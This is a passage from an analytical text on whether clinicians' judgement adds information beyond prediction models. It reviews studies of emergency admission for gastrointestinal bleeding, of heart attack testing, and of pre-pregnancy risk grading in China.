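Adding a clinician's judgement can improve a model's predictions even when the clinician has no private information, because the model may have used its own data badly. Suppose that two abnormal blood results are dangerous only when they occur together, but the model adds their separate effects. Adding the judgement of a doctor who knows about the combination will improve the predictions, even if the doctor has only the same data as the model.

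A lack of improvement can also be misleading. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), nurses at six New York emergency departments predicted, yes or no, whether each patient would be admitted. Over 46,912 visits, the nurses identified 64.8% of admissions with a false positive rate of 14.3%. At a threshold of 30%, the model identified 70.8%, and its reported accuracy implies a false positive rate of about 11%, so the nurses' point is below the model's ROC curve. When the researchers added the nurse's answer as a vote, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.2%, and they concluded that the nurses contributed nothing extra.

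But a vote gives the nurse's opinion a fixed weight, which may be far too large. With a smaller weight, fitted by regression, the opinion could still have improved the predictions. The model's inputs also already included much of the nurses' judgement, through their written notes and the urgency score assigned at triage. As with admission to intensive care, the outcome was itself a decision by hospital staff.

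### Swapping judgements between matched patients

Alur and colleagues designed a test that does not depend on how well anyone has fitted a model. It starts from the assumption that, among patients with the same recorded inputs, the clinician's judgement is unrelated to the outcome. The researchers then look for evidence against this assumption in five steps:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded inputs are identical, using each patient only once.
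2. Count the errors in the clinicians' actual judgements across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two patients' judgements if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, starting from the actual judgements each time.
5. Calculate the share of these shuffled versions that have fewer errors than the actual judgements, settling ties at random. This share is the p-value, apart from a small correction for the limited number of shuffles.

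If the clinicians know nothing relevant beyond the recorded inputs, only chance determines which of two patients with identical inputs gets which judgement. The actual judgements should then contain about as many errors as the shuffled versions. If they contain far fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, they must reflect relevant information that the inputs leave out.

A swap changes the number of errors only when the two patients had different outcomes and the doctors made different decisions about them. Suppose the doctors admitted the patient who later had a bad outcome and sent the other home. Both decisions were right, and swapping them would create one missed case and one false alarm. If the doctors had done the opposite, swapping would remove one error of each kind. The relative harm of the two errors therefore doesn't affect the result, and a doctor can't pass the test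 just by having a low threshold for admitting patients.

The researchers applied the test to the 3,617 patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, matching them on the nine inputs of the Glasgow-Blatchford score. They made 1,000 shuffled versions for each number of pairs.

| Pairs | Swap would add errors | Swap would remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
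| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

The first p-value is easy to check by hand. Only six of the 100 pairs affect it, and the doctors were right in five of them. If each were a coin flip, the chance of being right in all six would be 1/64, and in exactly five, 6/64. Ties with the observed result count as half, so the p-value is 1/64 + 3/64, or 0.0625, which is close to the simulated figure.

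Few pairs matter because the doctors admitted 86% of the patients, usually including both members of a pair. A study with 100 pairs would not have reached significance at the conventional 5% level, but the larger samples leave little doubt that the doctors' decisions contained extra information.

In the last row, 265 of the pairs were not exact matches. A formula could tell some of those patients apart, so the doctors might also have told them apart from the record. The researchers derive an upper limit on how much imperfect matching can raise the chance of a false positive, but the limit soon becomes too loose to be useful. If the actual arrangement of judgements in the worst-matched pair had a 51% chance instead of 50%, the limit for 100 pairs would be an extra 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percentage points. The actual increase could be far smaller, but the first four rows are safer evidence because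 all their matches are exact.

### Groups that a model cannot separate

Exact matches become scarce as the record gets richer. Even with nine inputs, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups, most of which contained only a handful of people. In their later paper, Alur and colleagues therefore group patients whom a chosen family of models cannot usefully separate, even if their records differ. A group qualifies if every model *f* in the family satisfies

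|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ α

within the group, where *X* is the record, *Y* the outcome and α a small number. In other words, no model's predictions rise and fall with the outcomes inside the group by more than a trivial amount. The researchers can then ask whether the clinician's judgement does.

For the bleeding patients, the family consisted of small decision trees, which split patients using up to three yes-or-no questions in a row about the nine inputs and the total score. This produced seven groups. Among 724 patients kept back for testing, the doctors' decisions were still associated with outcomes within the groups, except in the highest-risk group, where the doctors admitted everyone.

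The covariance between the doctor's judgement *Ŷ* and the outcome *Y* also shows how much the judgement can improve prediction. Within a group, the best straight-line prediction from *Ŷ* reduces the average squared error by Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)²/Var(*Ŷ*). Because *Ŷ* lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)².

In the earlier example of 100 patients with identical records, the doctor flags 20, including 7 of the 10 cases. The covariance is 0.07 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.05, so the average penalty must fall by at least 0.010. The variance of the flags is 0.16, so the actual reduction is 0.0025/0.16, or about 0.016. The penalty therefore falls from 0.09 to 0.074, as before.

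The gain for the real patients was smaller. Adding the doctors' decisions reduced the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a statistically significant difference. The doctors' extra information was detectable, but it did not clearly improve predictions for the patients as a whole.

A hospital might still use the doctors' judgement where it helps most. Alur and colleagues describe one policy that leaves the decision to the doctor in one of the seven groups and, in each of the other six, either admits everyone or discharges everyone. It would have automated 86% of decisions and lowered the false positive rate from 77.0% to 53.6%. But the true positive rate would have been 97.4%, below the 99% that clinical guidelines expect. The researchers also compared 2,187 policies on the same 724 test patients, so the best results are probably partly due to chance.

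### What a positive result means

A positive result shows that the doctors' decisions contained information missing from these nine inputs, but not that doctors predict better than the score. At face value, the doctors did worse, with 55% of their decisions correct, compared with 79% for a rule that admits patients who score above 7.

Much of that gap reflects different thresholds, however, because the rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome. Admitting everyone who scores above 0 would match the doctors' true positive rate of 99%, with a false positive rate of 81% compared with their 76%. Allowing for rounding, the doctors' point is roughly on the score's ROC curve or slightly above it. It should have been clearly above the curve if the doctors used the nine inputs as well as the score does and also had valuable information the score lacked. Either they made poorer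 use of the recorded facts, or their extra information mattered for only a few patients.

The signal may not come from something a doctor noticed. The bleeding patients came from three hospitals. If one hospital had sicker patients than the nine inputs indicated, and also admitted people more readily, admission would correlate with outcomes even if its doctors had no special insight. Matching patients within each hospital would guard against this. The test also assumes that admission does not affect the outcome, which is not quite true here.

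A model with more inputs might capture the information that the doctor's judgement adds, just as the patients' questionnaire seemed to leave the psychiatric clinicians with little to add. The result for the nine-input model therefore does not apply to a model that also uses the doctor's notes. Even if the doctor's judgement added nothing to such a model, the model would still depend on a doctor having asked the right questions, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, and written down the answers.

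## Hospital records: who is tested for heart attack

Hospital records cover far more patients than a bedside study can, but they rarely include a doctor's stated probability, and the diagnosis is usually missing for patients whom no doctor tested. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) worked around both limitations to study how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They concluded that the doctors tested many patients who were unlikely to benefit and failed to test others who were in danger. The study was published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022.

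### The decision, the data and the model

Mullainathan and Obermeyer use "heart attack" to mean a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. The symptoms can be as mild as nausea or a slight squeezing in the chest, which acid reflux can also cause. A doctor who has any suspicion of a heart attack orders an ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, but neither test can confirm a blockage.

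Catheterisation can show whether an artery is blocked. A cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays, and can open a blockage during the same procedure by inserting a small tube called a stent. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021, appendix) put the cost at $28,000 and the risk of a stroke at 0.44%. The alternative is a stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise or after a drug. It costs about $4,000 and is not invasive, but a patient with a positive result still needs catheterisation. Mullainathan and Obermeyer count a patient as tested if they had either procedure within ten days of the visit.

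After exclusions, the records cover 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 people to a leading American teaching hospital from January 2010 to May 2015. The researchers kept patients with apparently unrelated complaints, because a few people with a blockage had come in with a nosebleed or a sore foot. Doctors tested patients in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery.

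The model uses 16,405 items, including the patient's age and sex, the main symptom noted on arrival, and two years of diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and vital signs. It leaves out everything recorded after the patient reached the triage desk, including the ECG, because a doctor's suspicion affects who gets one. It predicts the yield of testing, the chance that a test will lead to a stent or bypass within ten days. The researchers use whether the patient received one of these treatments as the test result, reasoning that a cardiologist would not begin an emergency catheterisation without intending to treat any blockage. They trained the model on about three-quarters of the patients and evaluated it on the rest.

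### How outcomes can reveal a prediction error

Suppose a doctor estimates every patient's risk correctly, using the record and private information, and tests everyone above 10%. Any group of tested patients, however the researchers choose it, should have a yield above 10%, and fewer than 10% of any untested group should have a blockage. Lowering the threshold would reduce the yield among some tested patients but leave fewer high-risk patients untested.

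Doctors who estimated risk accurately and applied one threshold would therefore not test a group with a very low yield while leaving a high-risk group untested. Being paid for each test could explain the low yield, because it gives doctors a reason to lower their threshold, but it could not explain why high-risk patients go untested.

The researchers use the model to find groups of patients in which the doctors made mistakes. Its probabilities don't have to be right, because the researchers judge each group by what happened to the patients. A poor model would be less likely to find these groups. This reasoning holds only if the same threshold suits everyone in a group, so the researchers had to deal separately with patients too frail for treatment.

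### Tests that rarely led to treatment

The outcome is known for tested patients. The researchers divided these patients into five equal groups by predicted risk. The last column applies the same risk boundaries to all patients, tested or not.

| Predicted risk | Yield of tests | Cost per life-year | Share of all patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
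| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |
| Everyone | 14.6% | $89,714 | 2.9% |

To calculate the cost per life-year, Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimated each patient's life expectancy and how much a heart attack would shorten it. Based on clinical trials, they assumed that treatment prevents a quarter of that loss. Varying that share from 20% to 30% still gives a cost of between $1.0 million and $2.0 million in the lowest-risk fifth.

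Testing costs an average of $89,714 per life-year, well below a commonly used limit of $150,000, but the cost varies greatly between patients, and 62% of the tests exceed the limit. Doctors chose to test patients whose records indicated low risk, and only about one in 90 tests in the lowest-risk fifth led to treatment. That rate would have been higher if doctors had usually had a good reason for testing that was not in the records.

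Some of the waste comes from which test is used rather than which patient is tested. According to the appendix, catheterisation was good value in the three highest-risk fifths of patients, while stress tests were poor value even in the highest-risk fifth, where they cost $465,476 per life-year.

Doctors who judge risk accurately but test at a very low threshold would also have low yields, so the yields alone do not show that doctors misjudged the risk. The appendix cites surveys in which emergency doctors would tolerate missing a heart attack in up to 1% of cases. A doctor with that tolerance might well test a patient whose risk is 1.1%. The calculation also gives no value to the reassurance or information for later care that a negative result can provide. The evidence for poor prediction therefore also depends on finding high-risk patients whom the doctors left untested.

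### High-risk patients who went untested

Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk fifth. The model alone can't show that the other 62% needed a test, because it was trained on test results from patients whom doctors had chosen to test. If its predictions held for untested patients, testing the high-risk ones in the evaluation data would have produced 2,738 positive results. The doctors had found 266, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider a tenfold difference implausible.

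ECGs help to explain why the model overestimated the risk. They gave doctors information that the model lacked, and the doctors used it well. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those whose ECG showed a warning sign called ST elevation were 7 percentage points more likely to be tested, and the yield of testing was 25 points higher for them. When the researchers added the ECG tracings to the model, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients who had an ECG, including all of the highest-risk untested ones.

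Because the true diagnosis is missing for untested patients, the researchers used what happened over the next 30 days as a stand-in. They counted three kinds of adverse event:

- a later diagnosis of heart attack, confirmed by a troponin test,
- a cardiac arrest or dangerous heart rhythm,
- death, found through Social Security records.

Apart from deaths, the data included only events treated within the same health system. An unaffiliated hospital two blocks away probably treated others, so the true rates may be higher.

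They compared the rates with a limit of 2% in 30 days, taken from scoring rules, such as the HEART score, that emergency doctors use to decide who needs further tests. They argue that doctors accept this limit and so would not knowingly leave patients above it untested, though they do not say it is the ideal limit.

Across all eligible untested patients, the adverse event rate was 1.1%, so testing everyone would make no sense. The rate was 15.6% in the highest-risk tenth and 6.8% in the next tenth. The boundaries of these tenths again come from tested patients, so the two groups together contain only 0.9% of the untested, or roughly 540 visits in the evaluation data. About 90 of those visits are in the top group, so the 15.6% represents only about 14 adverse events. The two groups' combined rate of 8.3% is more reliable.

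In this study, adverse events among untested patients became more common as predicted risk rose, so the model was useful for ranking these patients even though it overstated their risk. Schubert and colleagues' ECG models, by contrast, ranked untested patients worse than chance.

In the highest-risk quarter, 4.9% of patients had a confirmed heart attack or a dangerous heart rhythm. That is above 2% without counting any other deaths, which might have had causes a heart test would not have found.

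The 2% limit is lower than the one implied by the cost calculation for tested patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that the $150,000 limit corresponds to an adverse event rate of at least 3.4% among untested patients with the same predicted risk. Even 3.4% may be too low, because the untested patients were probably healthier than tested patients with similar records. The 8.3% rate is high enough to allow for some error in the limit, but a rate only slightly above 2% is not strong evidence of under-testing.

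### Were these patients too frail to treat?

A doctor may recognise a heart attack and still decide against catheterisation because the patient is too ill to benefit. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore excluded people aged 80 or over, people in nursing homes or hospices, and people with conditions such as dementia or metastatic cancer. From the untested group, they also removed anyone with a positive troponin result or a diagnosis of heart damage by the end of the visit, assuming that the doctor knew about the problem and had a reason not to pursue it. The untested patients whom the model flagged were on average 58.5 years old, close to the average for tested patients (57.8) and younger than that for patients with a recorded reason to avoid treatment (68.5).

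Some frailty may not appear in the record, so the researchers also looked for signs that the doctor had suspected a heart attack. A patient too frail for a stent can still benefit from drugs and closer monitoring. A doctor with even a slight suspicion would therefore order an ECG and a troponin test, which are cheap and almost harmless. If neither test appears in the record, the doctor probably did not recognise the risk.

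In the highest-risk quarter, 19% of patients had no stress test, catheterisation or ECG, and their adverse event rate was 4.3%. The rate was 6.6% among the 41% of patients in the quarter who had no stress test, catheterisation or troponin result. Among all patients in the quarter who had neither a stress test nor catheterisation, it was 7.5%.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe both lower rates as significantly above 2%, but the evidence in their appendix is weaker for the ECG result. In the highest-risk fifth, the rate among patients without an ECG is 4.2%, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true rate could easily be 2%. The rate among those without a troponin test is 6.3%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, which is much clearer evidence of a rate above 2%. A missing test also doesn't always mean that the doctor saw no danger, since the patient may have refused tests or left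 early.

### The natural experiment with shifts

Differences between shifts provide more direct evidence. Triage staff can influence whether a doctor orders a test, for instance by mentioning that a patient with chest pain is sweating. Doctors test more often on some shifts than on others, and a patient's time of arrival determines which staff they meet. If the patients are otherwise similar, those on different shifts can be compared somewhat like the groups in a randomised trial.

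For each patient, Mullainathan and Obermeyer calculated the share of the other patients on the same shift who were tested. They then checked whether this share predicted what happened to the patient over the next year, adjusting for predicted risk, year, week, day of the week and hour. The analysis covered 123,289 first visits.

On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better than those who arrived during low-testing shifts. In the highest-risk fifth of patients, however, deaths within a year were about a third lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones, a difference of 2.5 or 2.6 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). The researchers found no such benefit for low-risk patients. For patients with a predicted risk near zero, the estimate suggests slightly more deaths on high-testing shifts.

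This method does not depend on the 2% limit, and it measures whether patients benefited from more testing, including any who were frail in ways the record did not show.

This comparison assumes that high-testing and low-testing shifts had similar patients, and that the shifts affected survival only through testing. Patients' age, sex, race, income and recorded heart risks did not differ significantly between shifts, and the difference in predicted risk was tiny. The yield of tests also did not indicate that high-testing shifts had sicker patients, although that estimate was imprecise. The second assumption is harder to check. A team that notices heart problems more often may also treat them faster or monitor patients more closely, which would help high-risk patients most, just as more testing would.

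The effect on deaths seems too large for testing alone to explain. The share of highest-risk patients tested was 5.8% in the quarter of shifts with the least testing and 32.3% in the quarter with the most. If the fall in deaths refers to a similar comparison, 265 more tests prevented about 26 deaths for every 1,000 of these patients. But in their cost calculation, the researchers assume that a fifth of heart attacks are fatal and that treatment prevents a quarter of the harm. On these assumptions, with a yield of 43%, 265 tests would prevent only about six deaths.

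Sampling error is large here and may explain part of the difference. Diagnosed patients also receive drugs and monitoring. Both groups received these in the trials behind the cost calculation, so the calculation may understate the value of a diagnosis. The evidence that high-risk patients benefit from more testing is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they benefit.

Estimates of how many patients doctors fail to test are even less certain. If doctors always tested patients in the highest-risk fifth at the rate seen on the highest-testing shifts, the total number of tests would rise by 15.6%. If they did the same in every risk group where testing appears cost-effective, the total would rise by 99.5%, but this assumes that cost-effectiveness results from tested patients also apply to untested ones. An August 2021 version of the paper gave a preferred estimate of 61%.

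On low-testing shifts, the share of patients tested was 87% lower than on high-testing shifts in the lowest-risk group and 82% lower in the highest-risk group. A doctor who estimated risks well and raised the threshold for testing would mainly cut tests on low-risk patients. A hospital that simply pressed its doctors to order fewer tests could lose many of the useful ones.

### What doctors seem to overlook

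To find out why doctors misjudge risk, Mullainathan and Obermeyer fitted a series of simple and complex models to patients' test results and checked how well each one predicted the doctors' decisions. They used LASSO, a form of regression that can keep a chosen number of variables and drop the rest. The model that best predicted test results used 224 variables, while the one that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49.

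The extra information in the larger model helped predict who had a blockage, but it was almost unrelated to whom the doctors tested. The doctors gave roughly sensible weights to the 49 variables in the smaller model. They seem to have used a fairly good but incomplete set of facts.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl had suggested the opposite, that people use too complex a model and a formula does better because it is simpler. Both could be true in their own settings. An emergency patient's record contains thousands of items, many of them slightly informative, and a busy doctor is unlikely to read two years of laboratory results. The 224-variable model may therefore use facts that the doctor could have read but never saw.

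Doctors also gave too much weight to symptoms, most obviously chest pain, and too little to earlier laboratory results and vital signs. Chest pain does raise the risk of a heart attack, but patients who reported it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk.

The effect was strongest for nine symptoms more typical of patients with a blockage than of other patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer link this to *representativeness*, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. Chest pain makes a doctor think of heart attacks, but a less typical complaint may not, even when the patient's risk is just as high.

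These comparisons are weaker than the evidence from outcomes because they use the model's risk estimate as the standard. The record lists "chest pain", but the doctor can ask whether the pain spreads to the arm or gets worse when the patient presses on the chest. Doctors who test many patients with chest pain may be responding partly to such details. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this part of the study exploratory.

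### Objections

The psychologist Gary Klein has written a critique of the study. One objection to such comparisons is that emergency doctors get little feedback. A doctor who sends a patient home may never learn that the patient had a heart attack a week later, whereas the researchers could train their model on thousands of known outcomes. So the comparison can't show how well doctors would predict if they regularly learned what happened to their patients. In the study, doctors with more years of experience tested less overall and matched their tests more closely to predicted risk, which suggests that doctors can learn. Lack of feedback explains the errors, but they can still harm patients.

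Another objection is that the model relies on medical expertise already in the record. Earlier doctors chose which diagnoses to enter and which blood tests to order, a nurse recorded the main symptom, and cardiologists decided who received a stent. In *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, Obermeyer lists as an open question how a model can do better than doctors when it uses data they collected.

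The study shows that emergency doctors did not make full use of what they and their colleagues had already recorded, but not that a machine could do without doctors. Leaving out information from after triage at least keeps the model's predictions from reflecting the suspicions of the doctor whose decision it helps assess.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's ECG analysis shows that untested patients also differ from tested ones in ways nobody recorded, so the study relies on later outcomes and differences between shifts. Comparing shifts provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested, and some of them may have had good reasons to avoid a test.

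### Evidence beyond one hospital

The main data come from a single hospital, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated parts of the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits in national claims data from Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. By the same $150,000 standard, 52.6% of tests were poor value, close to the 62% at the hospital.

The Medicare evidence for under-testing is weaker. Claims contain no ECGs or troponin results, so the researchers could not confirm heart attacks or check whether doctors had suspected one. They also lacked the shift times needed to repeat the natural experiment. Among the highest-risk untested patients, 3.8% had a diagnosed event within 30 days and another 1.5% died, a total of 5.3%. But the paper also gives 5.3% as the rate for all untested patients. The two figures can't both be right if, as the appendix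 reports, adverse events become more common as predicted risk rises. If the overall rate is close to 5.3%, the 2% limit is of little use in this older and sicker population.

A randomised trial could show whether giving doctors the predictions improves care. *Project 1* (2024), a grant record from the US National Institutes of Health, describes one called HEARTSPOT, with a project period that runs to August 2029. The trial will add a heart attack algorithm to a large health system's electronic records and give emergency doctors a risk estimate as they decide what to do. NBER, the American economic research organisation that holds the grant, says the trial will use a "previously developed AI prediction model" and measure both decisions and health outcomes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer acknowledge the same grant in their paper, but neither the grant record nor NBER's description names the model.

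HEARTSPOT focuses on patients with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, whom the original study excluded and for whom the benefit of invasive treatment is less certain. A good result would extend the earlier findings to these patients, but a disappointing one would not necessarily contradict those findings.

Accurate predictions may also fail to change what doctors do. MARS-ED, a randomised trial in the emergency department of a Dutch hospital, tested a different algorithm, according to the medical news outlet ReachMD. The algorithm's risk score had an AUC of 0.84, but doctors who saw it changed the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients. They received the score after assessing the patient and making a preliminary plan, which may have limited its influence. The score also measured a patient's general outlook, whereas a heart attack prediction informs a specific decision, whether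 to order a test.

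## Screening records: pregnancy risk in China

In the heart attack study, researchers knew the diagnosis only for patients whom doctors had tested. China's free pre-pregnancy checkups largely avoid this problem, because staff follow up pregnancies whether or not the doctor called the couple high-risk. The setting is also closer to population screening, because the couples come in to plan a pregnancy and the great majority go on to have a normal birth. In a 2025 study in *Management Science*, Feng and colleagues used the records to examine, for each doctor, whether a machine should take over the risk assessment.

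### The checkups and the doctors' flags

The programme began in 2010 and serves mostly rural couples who plan to conceive within six months. *Assortative mating on blood type*, a study of the same records, cites an official estimate that the programme reached over 95% of its target population in 2014 and 2015. Both partners give a medical history and have a physical examination and laboratory tests. The doctor then grades the couple as normal, high-risk wife, high-risk husband or both high-risk. Feng and colleagues counted any grade except normal as a flag.

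The study started with 3,330,304 couples whose pregnancies had a recorded outcome in 2014 or 2015. Removing records that lacked a doctor's grade or more than half of the other items left 1,137,010 couples, seen by 28,716 doctors. The excluded couples, about two-thirds of the total, may differ from those who remained. Of the remaining couples, 61,184 (5.38%) had an abnormal birth.

Doctors flagged 24% of the couples, with a true positive rate of 28.4% and a false positive rate of 23.8%. Flagging couples at random would make the two rates equal, so the doctors did barely better than chance. About 6.4% of the flagged couples had an abnormal birth, compared with 5.1% of the others.

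The doctors' poor results do not seem to come mainly from averaging, although averaging does make them look worse than they are, because some flagged almost everyone and others hardly anyone. Among doctors with many patients, a false positive rate 10 percentage points higher went with a true positive rate only about 9.6 points higher. This is roughly what would happen if doctors flagged more couples without being able to tell which ones were at risk.

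### Testing one doctor at a time

The researchers limited the comparison to the 584 doctors with more than 300 couples each. These doctors were 2% of the total but had seen 584,181 couples, about half of those in the data. The model was a random forest that averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees. It used 168 items about the two partners, including age, test results, illnesses, earlier pregnancies and lifestyle.

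Feng and colleagues trained the machine on 40% of the couples and used another 30% to draw its ROC curve. They assessed the doctors on this combined 70% and kept the remaining 30% to measure the results. On those held-out couples, the machine had a modest AUC of 0.685.

The machine's probabilities were also poorly calibrated. A regression in the paper implies that its average predicted risk was about 21%, while about 5% of the couples had an abnormal birth. This does not affect the ROC curve, but a clinic would need to correct these risks before quoting them to couples.

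The first test allows for uncertainty in a doctor's measured rates by drawing an ellipse around the doctor's point on the ROC graph, large enough to contain the true pair of rates in 95% of repeated samples. It then combines the lowest false positive rate in the ellipse with the highest true positive rate. If this combination is still below the machine's curve, at least one machine threshold beats every point in the ellipse on both rates, and the machine replaces the doctor.

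If an ellipse lies entirely below the curve, each point inside it is worse than some machine threshold, but no single threshold is necessarily better than all of them, and a clinic has to choose one. If it chose the threshold that matched the doctor's measured false positive rate, there would be about a 50% chance that the doctor's true rate was lower than the machine's.

The second test is Bayesian. Each couple belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the doctor flagged them and whether the birth was normal. From the four counts, and a prior that adds very little to them, the researchers simulate many pairs of rates that the doctor might really have. For each point on the machine's curve, they calculate the share of simulated pairs that it beats on both rates. If α is the machine's false positive rate at that point and *g*(α) its true positive rate, the test finds the α that maximises

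P(doctor's FPR ≥ α and doctor's TPR ≤ *g*(α), given the data).

The machine replaces the doctor if this probability is at least 95%. In the paper, it was 96.6% for one doctor, who was replaced, and 31.8% for another, who was not.

The tests can give the same doctor different results depending on how many couples the doctor has seen. Suppose a doctor flags 20% of couples at random, so that the true and false positive rates are both 20%, and 5% of births are abnormal. The curve TPR = √FPR from the earlier examples can replace the real machine's curve here, because its AUC of 0.67 is close to the real machine's. The table assumes that the doctor's measured rates equal the true ones.

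| Couples judged | Most flattering combination (FPR, TPR) | Machine's TPR at that FPR | First test | Bayesian probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14.2%, 45.3% | 37.7% | Keep | About 94% (keep) |
| 500 | 15.5%, 39.6% | 39.4% | Keep | About 98% (replace) |
| 1,000 | 16.8%, 33.8% | 41.0% | Replace | Over 99% (replace) |

The first test keeps this doctor after 500 couples, even though they have no skill. The Bayesian test is less cautious, but it also keeps them, narrowly, after 300.

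### What happened on the held-out couples

The machine replaced 175 of the 584 doctors (30.0%) under the first test and 269 (46.1%) under the Bayesian test. The first test gives a range of suitable machine thresholds for each replaced doctor, so the table shows both ends.

| Who decides | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| First test, lowest machine thresholds | 33.3% | 20.2% |
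| First test, highest machine thresholds | 29.7% | 18.4% |
| Bayesian test | 33.2% | 18.6% |

Among 10,000 such couples, about 513 would have an abnormal birth. The doctors alone would flag 116 of these couples and 1,959 of the others. Flagging the same number of couples at random would catch about 106 of the 513. The Bayesian combination would flag 170 of the 513 and 1,761 of the others, so it would find 54 more abnormal births with 198 fewer false alarms. It would still miss two-thirds of the abnormal births, and only about 9% of the couples it flagged would have an abnormal birth.

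Much of the gain came from selecting which doctors to replace. Under the Bayesian test, the machine replaced doctors' decisions in about 59% of all cases. When Feng and colleagues assigned it a random 60% of cases across all doctors, the true positive rate was 28.9%, with almost the same false positive rate (18.5%). Replacing every doctor was not much better than replacing the 269.

The researchers also trained a model to predict which of the doctors' grades would turn out wrong, and used the machine's grades only for those cases. This worked no better than replacing all of a given doctor's grades.

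Under both tests, a doctor stays unless there is strong evidence that the machine does better. When Feng and colleagues instead kept a doctor only if there was strong evidence that the doctor did better than the machine, 6 or 7 of the 584 remained, depending on the exact rule. Even these results are weak evidence of exceptional skill, because the rule that kept 7 would have kept about 29 by chance if every doctor's true rates had been exactly on the machine's curve.

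The data show that nearly half of these doctors predicted worse than the machine, but are inconclusive about most of the others. Whether to keep the doctors with inconclusive results is a policy choice, because it depends on whether evidence is required to keep a doctor or to replace one.

### If more doctors had useful private information

In China, the combination of doctors and machine never rose above the machine's own ROC curve, because very few doctors were above it to begin with. Feng and colleagues also applied the Bayesian test to the 2,000 simulated doctors described earlier. In that simulation the combination did rise above the machine's curve, because the test replaced many of the doctors who misread one of the recorded features and kept enough of those who used their private information correctly.

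The researchers decided how many doctors would be good and how much they would know, so the result shows only what is possible. It does show that a machine that performs better than the doctors on average need not replace all of them.

Letting doctors decide when to use the machine is riskier. In another simulation, a doctor judged half of the patients well and guessed about the rest. Handing exactly the guessed cases to the machine gave better results than the Bayesian test, but handing over the other half by mistake gave worse results than never using the machine.

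### Caseload and place of work

A doctor whose true rates are below the curve becomes more likely to be replaced with each additional case, even if their skill stays the same. The 46.1% is therefore not an estimate of the share of doctors who are worse than the machine. The number of cases the machine took over implies that the replaced doctors had seen an average of about 1,280 couples each, and the others about 760.

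Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and provide evidence for it. In their regression, doubling a doctor's caseload raised the odds of replacement by about 85%. Yet among doctors with the same false positive rate, caseload had almost no relation to the true positive rate, so busier doctors were apparently no worse. When the researchers repeated the Bayesian test on the 367 doctors with at least 500 couples, the share replaced rose to 54.8%.

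They point out that the rule favours junior doctors, who keep deciding until enough cases have accumulated to show that the machine is better. This gives juniors time to learn, but their early patients may get worse decisions. The test excluded the 28,132 doctors with 300 couples or fewer.

Caseload also complicates the comparison between county hospitals, which mainly serve urban residents, and township clinics, which mainly serve rural ones. The table covers the 480 doctors whose workplace is given and uses the Bayesian test. The typical caseload is the geometric mean, so very busy doctors affect it less than they would an ordinary average.

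| Where the doctor had worked | Doctors | Typical caseload | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| County hospital only | 161 | 675 | 39.8% |
| Township clinic only | 43 | 607 | 51.2% |
| Both | 276 | 895 | 52.2% |

Doctors who had worked in both places had the largest caseloads, which probably explains part of their high replacement rate. The township doctors are more informative, because the machine replaced a larger share of them than of the county doctors even though they had seen slightly fewer couples. But there were only 43 township doctors, and neither their replacement rate nor their accuracy differed significantly from that of doctors who had worked in both places.

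The better-supported finding is that doctors who had worked only in county hospitals caught slightly more cases than doctors who had worked in both. Their true positive rate was about 1.8 percentage points higher at the same false positive rate, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. An early abstract of the paper highlighted the rural result and suggested that AI would help most in less developed regions, but the abstract in *Management Science* leaves that result out.

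### What a high-risk grade means

The comparison treats a doctor's high-risk grade as a forecast of abnormal birth, but the doctor may not have meant it as one. *China's community-based strategy of universal preconception care in rural areas* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that in its first years the programme classified risk factors by what could be done about them instead of by how much danger they posed. Class A factors, such as smoking, are avoidable, and class B factors, such as anaemia, benefit from treatment before conception. Class C conditions need monitoring during pregnancy, class D risks can only be diagnosed prenatally, and class X means that pregnancy is inadvisable.

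Among 2.1 million couples examined from 2010 to 2012, 68% had at least one risk factor. About 30% of the husbands drank alcohol and 29% smoked. A doctor who graded such a husband as high-risk may have wanted him to stop drinking or smoking, without thinking that an abnormal birth was likely. Doctors in the later data flagged only 24% of couples, so they cannot have flagged every couple with a risk factor. The standard they used is unclear and may have varied between doctors.

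The grades support this explanation. Among couples seen by the 584 doctors, 5.1% had an abnormal birth. The rate was 5.9% when the doctor flagged only the wife, 6.3% when the doctor flagged both partners, and 5.0% when the doctor flagged only the husband. Flags for the husband alone made up about 29% of all flags and did not identify couples at higher risk.

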